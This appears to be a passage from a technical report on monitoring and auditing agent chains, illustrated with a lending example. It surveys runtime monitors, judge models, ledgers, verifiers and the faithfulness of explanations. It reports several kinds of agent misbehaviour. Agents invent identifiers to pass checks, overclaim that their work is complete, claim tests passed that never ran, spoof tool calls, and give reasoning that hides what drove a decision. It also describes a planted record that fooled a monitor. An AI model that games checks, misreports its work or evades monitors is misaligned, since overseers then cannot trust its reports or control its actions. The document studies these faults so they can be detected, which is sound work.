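Range and freshness checks examine the contents of each reply. The lender might require a score between 0 and 1,000 and a credit file less than 30 days old. If the bureau stretched its scale to 1,250, the first score above 1,000 would raise an alarm. But the reversed scale passes because it stays within the old range. General rules learned from past replies can also be weak. In experiments by Dip and colleagues, such rules fired in 3.5% of runs with a fault and 6.2% of runs without one.

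Their stronger check uses arithmetic that any correct service must satisfy. If $N$ is the count that a service returns, $F$ the other conditions in the request and $C$ the condition under test, then

$$N(F \land C) + N(F \land \neg C) = N(F).$$

Suppose an applicant has missed nine payments, two of them in the past year. The data agent requests the past year's count, but the bureau ignores the date and returns nine. The software then requests the count for earlier years and the overall total. A working service would return two, seven and nine, and the first two counts would add up to the third. This one returns nine each time, so the first two add up to eighteen instead of nine. The check takes two extra queries and doesn't need a stored answer. It still can't detect the reversed score, because a consistent change of meaning doesn't affect the sums.

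A test call with a known answer can. The lender arranges with the bureau for a fictional applicant whose file never changes and whose score was 820 at approval. After the reversal, the same request returns 180. Chen and colleagues store a bank of such requests with trusted replies, resend a random selection and measure how far the new replies differ. If a change affects a fraction $\varphi$ of possible inputs, $m$ independent random calls find it with probability

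$$1 - (1-\varphi)^m.$$

If the bureau's switch from blank scores to zeros affects 5% of applicants, ten random test calls have a 40% chance of detecting it, and fifty have a 92% chance. A single test call for a fictional applicant with no borrowing history would reveal it immediately, so the lender should choose test cases that target known weak points.

Test calls are reliable only if the stored reply was correct and the bureau runs the fictional applicant through the same system as real ones. Tools that make payments or change records need a copy that the tester can reset. In the experiments, two altered tools passed every time because no stored request reached the part that had changed.

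### Readiness contracts

Levy and Berger combine these methods in their readiness contract. For an agent that extracts information from technical documents, it sets five minimum conditions:

- its sources and search index are reachable;
- sample queries return current and relevant material;
- its tools run and return the expected fields;
- its output has the required structure;
- it has an owner and somebody to escalate to.

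A scheduler tests the contract periodically and after relevant changes. A failure goes to the owner, or to an administrator if the work is important, and may restrict the agent's use until someone fixes the problem.

The framework covers nine classes of failure: model dependencies, tool calls, document retrieval, permissions and credentials, output format, workflow and scheduling, declining semantic quality, ownership, and governance. It includes ownership because an alarm is useless if it goes to someone who has left the organization.

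Levy and Berger also built a prototype auditor, a customised version of ChatGPT that reads evidence about an agent and classifies its problems. It separates confirmed findings from reproducible risks, unknowns and checks that don't apply. If the lender can't inspect the bureau's scoring method, for example, the auditor should mark that item unknown instead of passing it.

Levy and Berger tried the auditor on six scenarios, and it classified all six as expected. Four contained confirmed faults, such as a missing source document or an agent without an owner. The other two tested whether the auditor would report that it couldn't verify something. This is weak evidence, because Levy and Berger wrote both the scenarios and the expected answers, and they didn't measure the share of real failures the auditor would catch or its false alarm rate. The auditor also runs on a model that can change, so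 it needs the same retesting as the agents it examines.

### How often to test

Frequent tests cost money, slow the chain down and produce false alarms, as Levy and Berger acknowledge. The test calls may be cheap. Li and colleagues spent less than $8 on their whole study, including the language models, but they only used services that charged at most two cents a call, and a credit bureau may charge far more. Staff time is likely to cost more than the calls.

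Testing more often finds faults sooner but raises more false alarms. If a fault starts at a random moment, a daily test finds it after half a day on average. At the lender, around 165 applications pass through in that time. An hourly test reduces that to about 7. But suppose one run in 200 fails for a trivial reason, such as a brief network fault. The daily test then raises a false alarm about every 200 days, and the hourly one about every eight days. With 30 such tests running hourly, somebody gets three or four false alarms a day and may well stop reading them.

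Better tests can reduce false alarms. Dip and colleagues repeat a failed check once before acting on it. Chen and colleagues first measured how much each tool's replies vary when nothing is wrong. After one day, a test that counted every difference would have flagged 12 tools, but only 4 had changed by more than their usual variation.

The lender can also wait for a change before it runs the expensive tests. Bharti recommends rechecking a registry entry whenever its fingerprint changes, with a periodic sweep of everything else. Watching the entries that changed most in the past works poorly, because rechecking the top 5% would have caught only about 20% of the already known servers whose descriptions changed next. The lender still needs scheduled tests because a reversed score wouldn't trigger a recheck.

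Levy and Berger answer the cost objection by matching the frequency of tests to the harm a failure could do, with light checks for informal office helpers and strict ones for legal or financial work. They don't suggest intervals and have no data to derive them from. The lender clearly needs to test the bureau's score more often than the template for its letters. The test on the fictional applicant should run just before each batch of payments, because the lender can reopen a wrongful refusal the next morning but can't easily recover a loan it has already paid out.

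## The case for judging the whole sequence against policy

A chain can use working tools, stay within its permissions and still break the lender's policy. Many rules, such as the lender's rule about verifying income before a refusal, govern the order of steps, the time between them or their combination. Checking each step separately doesn't reveal violations of these rules, so compliance auditors want to judge the whole trace.

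The share of such rules varies by business. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) analysed the written policies in τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench with simulated airline, retail and telecom customers. Procedural requirements, such as identifying a customer before changing a booking, made up 67% of the airline's policy, 98% of the telecom company's and nearly all of the retailer's. Requirements that set out an ordered sequence made up 54% in telecom, where agents diagnose a fault, give an instruction and then verify the result, but less than 5% in the other two.

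Software can often wait to check an ordinary prerequisite until the agent proposes the final change, as long as it can look back at what happened earlier. So for most rules, how much history a check can use matters more than when it runs.

### One rule as a sentence, a formula and a machine

Take one rule from the lender's policy: no refusal unless the chain has first read a bureau record less than 24 hours old. Suppose the bureau compiles each record when the data agent asks for it, so the record's age is the time since the read. In temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time, the rule becomes

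$$\square\, \forall a\, \bigl(\text{refuse}(a) \rightarrow \blacklozenge_{[0,24)}\, \text{read}(a)\bigr).$$

The square means "at every moment", and $a$ stands for an application. The diamond with its subscript means "at some moment less than 24 hours ago". Both events refer to the same $a$, because otherwise the formula would allow one applicant to be refused on the basis of another applicant's fresh record.

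A monitor can apply this formula by keeping a small state machine for each application, with a clock that restarts at every read.

| Current state | The chain reads a record | The clock reaches 24 hours | The chain refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fresh record | Move to "fresh record", start the clock | Nothing changes | Move to "violation" |
| Fresh record | Stay, restart the clock | Move to "no fresh record" | Stay, the refusal complies |
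| Violation | Stay | Stay | Stay |

In a compliant run, the data agent reads the record at 09:00 on Monday, which moves the machine to "fresh record". The decision agent refuses the loan at 08:00 on Tuesday, when the clock shows 23 hours.

In a non-compliant run, the data agent also reads the record at 09:00 on Monday, but the applicant takes longer to send a payslip. At 09:00 on Tuesday the machine returns to "no fresh record". The decision agent refuses at 11:00, and the machine moves to "violation". Both runs contain the same permitted steps in the same order and differ only in the delay. If the data agent had read the record again at 10:00, the refusal would have complied.

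### Formal monitors

Runtime verification runs machines like this one against a live or recorded trace. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) presents it as a complement to proofs made before release, which usually need a complete and accurate model of the system. Nobody has such a model of a chain built on large language models, but a good log is enough to check what the chain did.

A language model can't yet write the formula alone. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, cites a test in which GPT-4o translated written planning tasks into a formal language. Its output was grammatically valid 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time, and the best specially trained model reached 34.2%. GPT-4o is an old model and planning tasks aren't lending rules, so the rates may not carry over. Mistranslation is still a danger,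 because a monitor with the wrong formula can report no violations in a month that had some. Ferrando also wants people to validate any formal rule that a language model drafts.

Somebody also has to map log entries to events such as "read" and "refuse". In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) did this by matching keywords in tool names. At first their software misclassified some Slack tools as approvals, because "Slack" contains "ack", their keyword for an acknowledgement. The corrected keywords gave exactly the right classes for 47 of 54 hand-labelled tool names.

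They then replayed recorded runs through MonPoly, an existing monitor for this kind of logic, without running any agent. The runs came mainly from AgentDojo, where attackers plant text in e-mails and files to hijack an agent, and from STAC, a set of 483 attacks built from tool calls that each look harmless alone. Each of five general rules required prior approval for one type of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, paying, sending data out, or changing a device or setting.

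The rules flagged 71.8% of the STAC attacks and 70.1% of the 1,931 AgentDojo attacks that had succeeded against GPT-4o. They also flagged 29.3% of 123 harmless runs, far too many for a lender to block every flagged run automatically. The logs contained almost no approvals (none in AgentDojo and 6 in STAC), so a rule that allowed payments only after approval flagged every payment. A plain list of keywords would have worked just as well. The logic did not cause the problem, since three other monitors flagged exactly the same number of STAC attacks.

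None of these logs had real timestamps either, so Kekatos and colleagues tested timed rules on logs they wrote themselves. MonPoly passed a data export 12 hours after consent and flagged one 48 hours after. The lender's 24-hour rule has the same form, so MonPoly can evaluate it, but the test doesn't show how accurate MonPoly would be on real logs.

Approvals are missing partly because of how the benchmarks work. A user in AgentDojo sends one message and has no later turn to approve anything. In τ-bench, whose policy requires agents to ask before changing a record, the user gives permission before the change in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs. A lender that wants to monitor approvals has to make its chain ask for them and log the answers.

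Rules that use more of the trace are more precise. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, a rule against any unapproved payment flagged 79.2% of successful attacks and 44.0% of harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues changed it to flag only payments to someone who had never appeared in the account records. The new rule flagged 70.0% of attacks and 24.0% of harmless runs. The comparison included only 25 harmless runs.

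But under the new rule, one planted line formatted like an account record made the monitor accept 94% of the payments it had flagged. Kekatos and colleagues fixed this by having the monitor trust a payee only if the name was returned by a lookup the agent itself had made, and this did not reduce detection. The lender needs the same precaution, since an applicant could upload a document that looks like a bureau record.

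*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) shows how a monitor with memory can check an agent's actions as it works. The software runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, observes the effects and decides whether to make them permanent. In the paper's example, an agent is allowed to upload a public report. The agent then copies a confidential inventory into the report and tries the same upload, but the software refuses because the file now carries a "sensitive" label. On two coding benchmarks, the software stopped every attack within its scope and wrongly blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. That scope excludes attacks whose harm lies only in meaning, and the software can't follow data in detail through a database, where a lender keeps most of its records.

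The main limit of all formal monitors is that they cannot judge what a text means. A formula can establish that the letter agent sent a letter after the refusal, but not that an applicant would understand it. R-Judge is a set of labelled agent records in which most of the unsafe cases depend on what a text says. The five general rules flagged only 23.6% of its unsafe records, and they also flagged 16.3% of its safe ones.

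### Judge models and ledgers

A judge model is a language model that decides whether a trace broke a rule. It takes the trace and a rule written in plain English rather than as a formula, and returns a verdict, often with a suspicion score. It can handle rules about meaning, but its own errors need to be measured. It also has to reread the whole trace for every new rule, and its accuracy can depend on the wording.

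*Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) tests an arrangement that needs less computation. A writer model reads each trace once, without seeing any policy, and writes a short factual account of what the agent did, called a ledger. When a rule is introduced later, a reader model checks it against the ledger alone. The lender could introduce a rule in June and apply it to January's runs.

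The test used 900 traces, 300 each from τ-bench, τ²-bench and SHADE-Arena, where some agents pursue a hidden side task. Nagarajan and colleagues wrote eight sets of rules. Some prohibited a single action, some restated those prohibitions without naming tools, and some combined several facts, such as a $100 limit on total payments in a run. Scripts determined the correct answers from the tool logs, so no model graded its own output.

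A small model with 12 billion parameters both wrote the ledgers and read them. On four of the eight sets, it was significantly more accurate when it read ledgers written as a chronological narrative than when it read full traces. There was no detectable difference on the other four. The AUC in the table is the chance that a rule-breaking trace gets a higher suspicion score than one that followed the rule, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. All the figures come from SHADE-Arena.

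| Test | Ledger, 12B model | Full trace, 12B model | Full trace, 31B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on rules that combine facts | 0.777 | 0.706 | 0.713 |
| Violations of those rules caught, with at most 10% false alarms | 60% | 6% | 45% |
| Pairs of edited rules with opposite answers, both judged correctly | 88% | 60% | 92% |

Most of the gain on combined facts came from one rule, which forbade e-mails to anyone the user hadn't mentioned. Keeping the ledger short seems to help, because adding the full action log back lowered its AUC on these rules to 0.691.

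A ledger saves money only if the lender reuses it. For one rule on a SHADE-Arena trace, writing and reading a ledger took about 34,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), compared with 30,000 for reading the trace directly. For eight rules checked separately, using the ledger took 45,000 to 50,000 tokens, while rereading the trace each time took 240,000. If the lender already knows all its rules, it can have a judge model check them all in one call, which may remove most of the saving.

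A ledger can omit details needed to check a policy. One ledger combined ten purchases into a single line and lost the amount that a spending rule needed. Even the narrative ledgers kept the recipient, amount or file next to its action in only 71% of the cases that Nagarajan and colleagues audited. On computer-use tasks, where the evidence lay in long file contents and command outputs, the ledger's AUC was 0.770, compared with 0.896 for the full trace. Ledgers also did worse on rules about message content.

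The lender couldn't check the 24-hour rule with a ledger that records "read bureau file" without the time. It should keep the original traces, as Nagarajan and colleagues advise. They didn't test agents that try to keep evidence out of the ledger.

A script may be enough for rules about single actions. Where the logs recorded the inputs to each tool call, a plain list of calls scored 0.963 on τ-bench's single-action rules, compared with 0.938 for the ledger. On rules that combined facts, the list was no better than chance.

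### Blocking a step does not finish the task

The lender could use any check fast enough to block a step before it happens. Blocking the step prevents a violation, but the applicant still needs a decision. Dantas and colleagues consider one result on this point the most consequential in their survey, though it comes from a single study. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, for 2,970 runs in total. In one arrangement, a verifier compared each proposed action with the policy and sent non-compliant ones back for revision.

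The verifier intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions, though Sah and colleagues elsewhere give this figure as a share of runs. Yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and within policy. They rarely recovered after the verifier blocked an action. In runs with a block, GPT-OSS-20B still completed the task 21% of the time on simpler tasks, but nearly 0% of the time on complex retail tasks. In many of the unsafe completions, the agent had invented a customer identifier to get past the identity check.

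Sah and colleagues use "verifier tax" to mean the added length and computation, which came to between 2.0 and 2.8 times as many tokens. Dantas and colleagues use it to mean the gap between blocking unsafe steps and completing tasks safely.

The size of that gap is uncertain. If the verifier rejected three proposals in one turn, the software carried out the last one anyway, so some unsafe actions went through because checking had stopped. The models were also small and probably couldn't have finished many of the tasks under any setup. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the finding "Very Low", partly because nobody has replicated it. In Santos-Grueiro's coding experiments, after a refusal, stronger models usually continued by a route their instructions permitted.

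The alternative that software offers an agent after a block seems to matter a great deal. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, a system that makes the model generate a compliant tool call in place of a forbidden one. With GPT-5, Agent-C raised compliance from 83.7% to 100% and task completion from 66.1% to 70.6%. Dantas and colleagues give this kind of evidence the same low rating.

Kang and colleagues built PolicyGuide to keep the agent from reaching a block. A language model first converts the written policy into a workflow graph, which shows each required step and what may follow it. Before the agent answers each customer message, a separate verifier finds the first unmet step in the graph and prompts the agent to complete it. The table gives the share of tasks that a GPT 5.4 agent completed correctly in all four attempts.

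| Domain | Requirements that fix an order | No guide | Check on each proposed change | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 4.7% | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail | 3.6% | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecom | 54.0% | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

PolicyGuide's large gain over the ordinary check came in telecom, where order matters most. In the other two domains, it did little better than the ordinary check. On airline tasks where the right response was to refuse a forbidden change, the ordinary check scored 100% and PolicyGuide scored 91.7%.

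Both the graph and the separate verifier contributed to PolicyGuide's results. It succeeded on 67.5% of 40 telecom tasks, compared with 35.0% when the verifier had only the policy text and 32.5% when the agent had the graph but no verifier. However, an agent can still get a blocked change through by ignoring the advice and immediately repeating the change. All the customers were simulated.

The lender faces the same choice when a decision agent tries to refuse an application on an old bureau record. Just blocking the refusal may leave the application undecided, or the agent may approve the loan instead, because the 24-hour rule doesn't cover approvals. Telling the agent to fetch a new record and decide again is more likely to produce a proper decision. The lender has to check this by counting applications decided within policy, because a count of blocked refusals would look good whether or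 not proper decisions followed.

### What a clean sample proves

A formal monitor can check all 10,000 of the lender's runs each month, but human reviewers can't. Suppose they pick 300 traces at random and find no violations. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of such a result is $(1-p)^{300}$. The largest rate still compatible with it at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

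Even if the sample is clean, the violation rate could therefore still be as high as about 1%, or roughly 100 runs a month. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of traces, so the lender would need about 3,000 clean traces to lower it to 0.1%.

The calculation assumes that every sampled trace could have broken the rule and that reviewers would have noticed if it had. But approvals can't break the 24-hour rule. If the lender refuses 40% of applications, 300 random traces contain about 120 refusals, so the upper limit on the violation rate among refusals is 2.5%. Drawing all 300 traces from the refusals lowers that limit to 1%, but if reviewers spot only 70% of violations, it rises to about 1.4%.

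### When reviewers disagree about the rule

One objection to all these methods is that written policy is often too ambiguous to check. Even the 24-hour rule has two meanings once the bureau may return a stored copy. If the data agent reads a copy that is 20 hours old and the decision agent refuses 10 hours later, the record was within the limit when read but 30 hours old at the refusal. Whoever writes the formula has to choose one meaning, but a judge model can apply either without stating which, and may not apply the same one every time.

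Nagarajan and colleagues ran into this problem and dropped two τ-bench rules because the wording was ambiguous. For two other rules, about the content of messages, two models supplied the labels and people settled the disagreements. The main results therefore concern rules clear enough for a script to do the labelling, and much of a real lending policy will be harder to label.

The best reply is to measure how far people disagree before scoring any monitor. Two reviewers can judge the same 200 traces without seeing each other's answers. Raw agreement flatters them when violations are rare, so statisticians use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

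$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}.$$

If two reviewers each flag 10% of traces, they would agree on 82% by chance. Observed agreement of 90% then gives a kappa of only 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Dantas and colleagues checked their own survey this way. Three of them separately applied the written selection criteria to 37 papers and agreed unanimously on 32, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.81. But all three rejected three papers that the survey had already included, even though one of these raters had made the original selection.

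A monitor's agreement with a reviewer means little unless we also know how well reviewers agree with each other. If reviewers' agreement with each other is only 0.44, a monitor that scores 0.44 against one of them may be as good as another reviewer, or it may share that reviewer's reading of the rule. The policy's owner can also use the traces on which reviewers disagree to find which words to change. Changing the rule to "a record the bureau issued less than 24 hours before the refusal" would probably improve agreement more than a better monitor could.

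## The case for and against using explanations as evidence

Checks on authority, tools and policy examine what the chain did, but people mostly read what its agents wrote about it. When the lender refuses an application, the decision agent files a note listing the documents it read and the reason for the refusal. The letter agent then sends the applicant a reason. The list of documents, the reason in the note and the reason in the letter are separate claims. Any of them can be false while the others are true, so each needs its own test.

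A false explanation usually reads well, because a language model writes explanations the way it writes anything else, by producing text that fits the material it has been given. The letter agent receives a refusal, a modest income and a short credit history. Lenders often refuse loans because of low income, so a sentence about income fits whether or not income affected the score. A reviewer therefore can't find the error by reading the letter more carefully.

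### Comparing reports with the log

An agent's claims about its actions are the easiest to check, because the surrounding software records every tool call. A reviewer splits the explanation into single statements, looks for the call that would make each one true, and confirms that the call succeeded. If the explanation says the agent read three payslips but the log shows that it opened only one, the explanation is false. The reviewer also looks for logged actions that the explanation leaves out, such as a second request to the credit bureau.

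Agents often fail this test on long tasks. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as the code of a payments service. A file counted as read if even one line unique to it appeared in a tool's output. By that lenient measure, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report was misleading because it either claimed a complete review (52.8%) or didn't mention the gap (27.5%). Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, while runs that opened every file missed 32%.

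Using sub-agents did not make the models' reports more honest. Smyth and colleagues reran the tasks on six of the models, once requiring sub-agents and once prohibiting them. With sub-agents, the models covered more files, but when a review was still incomplete, they failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. The tasks were deliberately demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce this behaviour, so these rates probably don't apply to a short job like reading a payslip.

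Reports from ordinary work also leave out most of what happened. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 5,851 recorded sessions between software developers and coding agents. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions. A summary has to be shorter than the log, so this isn't a fault in itself. More worryingly, the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the abandoned plan instead of the log.

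Claims about outcomes need particular care. In one session the agent reported that all tests had passed, but the log contained only searches through the test files and no test run. "Income verified" is the same kind of claim, so the reviewer should check the log for the call that verified the income.

Matching claims to logs is hard to automate. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model for the unclear cases, and it marked 67% of 99 sampled claims as supported, while a person reading the same logs marked 36%. The lender should use rules to match claims that name a file, an amount or a tool, and have people check the rest.

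The log is good evidence only if the agent can't write to it. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into the OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. METR found clear evidence of spoofed tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

### Where a reason gets lost between agents

Suppose the decision agent's note reads "score below threshold, mainly because of limited credit history; income modest but adequate". A coordinating agent shortens this to "score too low, modest income". The letter agent then tells the applicant that her income is too low. Each step kept something from the one before, but the main reason changed from limited credit history to low income.

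*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) measured this kind of loss in six models that had to pass on rules they had worked out themselves. Most of the loss came from summarising summaries, and that loss disappeared when the agents wrote each summary from the original record. The letter agent should therefore receive the decision agent's score record, not just another agent's summary of it. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) describes a simpler failure, in which one agent computes something important but never passes it to the component that writes the final verdict.

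The lender can find the step where a reason changed by comparing each agent's output with the original claim. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) does this by estimating whether each text implies the other. If the output implies the original but the original doesn't imply the output, an agent has added something. If neither implies the other and they don't conflict, the claim has drifted or disappeared. "Income too low" would probably count as contradicting "modest but adequate". The framework also checks whether each agent keeps the source and support status it received, but a false claim can keep its support status through the whole chain.

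### Changing the reason to see whether the decision changes

A log can't show why the agent refused. To test the reason given in the refusal letter, the lender reruns the decision in a copy of the chain that sends no letters and changes no records. The lender first changes the factor the letter cites and checks whether the decision changes. It then restores that factor and repeats the test with one the letter doesn't mention.

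An applicant earns 2,400 a month and has a thin credit file. The letter cites her income. The test raises her income to 3,000, which is what the lender's typical approved applicant earns. As before, uncertainty is subtracted from her score, and the pass mark is 600.

| Version of the application | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 640 − 60 = 580 | Refuse |
| Income raised to 3,000 | 650 − 60 = 590 | Refuse |
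| Thin-file marker removed | 640 − 20 = 620 | Approve |
| Both changes | 650 − 20 = 630 | Approve |

The thin file decided this case, so the letter is false.

The refusal at the higher income doesn't prove this on its own, because two reasons can each be enough for a refusal. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States that has assets above the limit and also owns a suitable home, either of which disqualifies it. An explanation that cites only the assets is true, but the family would still be refused if it reduced them. The lender therefore has to look at the whole pattern of results.

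| | Thin file alone decides | Either reason is enough | Refusal needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change income only | Refuse | Refuse | Approve |
| Change thin-file marker only | Approve | Refuse | Approve |
| Change both | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| Letter that cites only income | False | True, but acting on it fails | True, and acting on it works |

Explanations commonly omit some of the reasons for a denial. Arunkumar V collected explanations from 20 models for denials under seven sets of rules, including rules for US benefits. When a denial had several reasons and the explanation stated at least one in full, acting on the explanation still left the person refused in 37% of cases. The strongest commercial models did much better overall, giving people something that could work in 92% to 99% of such denials. Asking for every reason helped all the open models that had room to improve,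 and the lender can easily add that request to the letter agent's instructions.

Arunkumar V recommends building the explanation from the decision function. At the lender, software would calculate which factors moved the score, and the letter agent would only put them into words. This works well when the score comes from a formula, but a language model that assesses an application as a whole has no formula to read the reasons from.

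Measures of fidelity can also disagree. Let $s$ be the model's probability of refusal, $x$ the application and $R$ the stated reasons. Two common measures are

$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x_R), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x_{\setminus R}),$$

where $x_R$ keeps only the stated reasons and $x_{\setminus R}$ removes them. A faithful explanation should have low sufficiency, because the stated reasons alone still produce the refusal, and high comprehensiveness, because removing them weakens it. When either low income or a thin file is enough, a letter citing income does well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that these measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. They argue that the setting has to justify the choice between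 them. US lenders have to tell applicants the principal reasons for a refusal, and an applicant mostly wants to know what would change the answer, which is a good argument for testing what happens when the stated reasons change.

The tester should fix the size of each change beforehand, because a large enough rise in income could make almost any letter about income look true. For example, if every extra 600 of income adds 10 points, an income of 3,600 would bring the score to exactly 600 and reverse the refusal. Each version also needs several runs, because a model can answer differently each time. If the chain refuses the original application in 19 of 20 runs, the higher-income version in 18 and the version without the marker in 2, removing the marker clearly affects the decision far more than raising the income does.

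The changed application also has to describe an applicant who could exist. It doesn't if the thin-file marker is removed but the record still shows only a single four-month-old account. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem in most of its tests by comparing real records that differed in at most two features. The lender can look for such pairs among its past applicants.

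The same runs test both the note and the letter. If the note cites the thin file and the letter cites income, the reason changed between the agents. If both cite income, the decision agent misstated its own reason, and a better handover won't fix the letter.

### A fidelity rate

The lender can turn these tests into a number it follows from month to month:

$$\text{fidelity rate} = \frac{\text{tested refusals in which every stated reason made a difference}}{\text{all tested refusals}}.$$

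A reason makes a difference if changing it reverses the decision in at least one of the combinations tested. Income therefore fails this test in the worked case, but it passes when either reason alone is enough. The lender should separately count the letters that would help, meaning those where changing all the stated reasons together reverses the refusal.

Suppose the lender tests a random 200 of its roughly 4,000 refusals each month. If 184 letters pass, the fidelity rate is 92%, with a margin of error of about 4 points. A fall to 88% the next month could easily be chance, but a fall to 80% almost certainly isn't. A random sample may contain only 20 or 30 thin-file applicants, so the lender should sample that group separately. It should also rerun a fixed set of past applications after each change of model or prompt, because a different mix of applicants can change the monthly rate even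 if the agents behave as before.

A new method of marking the letters can also change the rate. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 model responses produced fidelity rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. If the lender changes its method, it has to re-mark some old letters before comparing new figures with earlier ones.

### What reasoning text shows and what it omits

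Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. The best argument for reading it is that it can show intent before an action. A decision agent might write "the bureau record is out of date, but a refusal will close the case" before it sends the refusal, and software that reads this could hold the call. A log of tool calls would show the refusal only after the agent had made the call. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites OpenAI's statement that monitoring its agents' reasoning would probably have caught the attack on Hugging Face, had the monitor been running. OpenAI made that judgment after the event, but reasoning text could be most useful in this kind of case.

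The main argument against relying on this text is that it can omit what mattered. Davies and Bearman describe three ways this happens, each with its own test:

- The model settles on an answer and then writes reasons for it. Researchers plant a cue that influences the answer and check whether the text mentions it.
- The model needs the extra words to compute the answer, but the words don't describe the computation. Researchers alter or delete part of the text and see whether the answer suffers as expected.
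- The model hides information in its choice of words. Researchers reword the text without changing its apparent meaning and see whether performance drops.

No single test detects all three. Davies and Bearman found that none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publishes results from a comprehensive set.

In experiments from 2025, which Young summarises, Anthropic researchers inserted hints into multiple-choice questions, for example by suggesting that the user favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning text mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The texts that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a more detailed explanation isn't necessarily more honest. When training led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than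 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test in 2026 with the same six types of hint and 12 open models. Individual models acknowledged the hints 39.7% to 89.9% of the time, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. If the lender keeps only the decision agent's final note, it may therefore discard the reasoning text, which is more likely to mention what influenced the decision.

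The problem also occurs without planted hints, which are artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for inconsistencies on standard questions, such as a model giving the same answer to two questions that should have opposite answers and justifying it differently each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

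Mayne and colleagues point out that newer models fall for hints less often, which leaves hint tests with less to measure. They ask instead whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

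If an observer predicts 80% of a model's decisions correctly without its explanations and 86% with them, the explanations have cut the observer's errors by 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, this reduction ranged from 11% to 36.5%. But 5% to 15% of explanations misled all five models that served as observers. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

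Mayne and colleagues also replaced models' explanations with ones from other models that had reached the same answer. The models' own explanations produced gains that were 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher, depending on the model family. The advantage is small, but it gives the lender another reason to pass the decision agent's own account to the letter agent.

Newer models aren't always easier to check. OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor through its reasoning text than its predecessor.

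### Using a signal that is sometimes wrong

People who use explanations reply that an imperfect signal can still be useful, provided its error rate is known and no decision rests on it alone. Mayne and colleagues similarly argue that explanations complement other ways of examining a model.

Suppose 400 of the lender's 4,000 monthly refusals rest on a factor that its policy doesn't allow. A check of the reasoning text correctly flags 60% of these, or 240, and wrongly flags 5% of the other 3,600, or 180. Reviewers who read the 420 flagged files find 240 bad refusals, while a random 420 would contain about 42. The check is wrong in many cases, but it helps reviewers find almost six times as many bad refusals in the same number of files.

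The calculation depends on the 60% and the 5% being right for this chain, and the lender can't get those numbers from published studies. The gain that Mayne and colleagues measured averaged 6% on moral dilemmas and 43% on diabetes cases, so the lender has to measer its own agents on its own refusals. Even a careful measurement may not hold if a model has a reason to hide something. Mayne and colleagues tested models with no clear incentive to mislead, and they say nobody yet knows how fidelity in that setting relates to fidelity when a model is trying to conceal its reasoning.

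The lender can therefore use reasoning text to choose which refusals to rerun first, but it shouldn't clear a refusal just because its text wasn't flagged. In this example, 160 of the 3,580 unflagged refusals are wrong, and the lender is likely to find them only by changing the facts and rerunning the decisions.

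## The case for watching behaviour statistically

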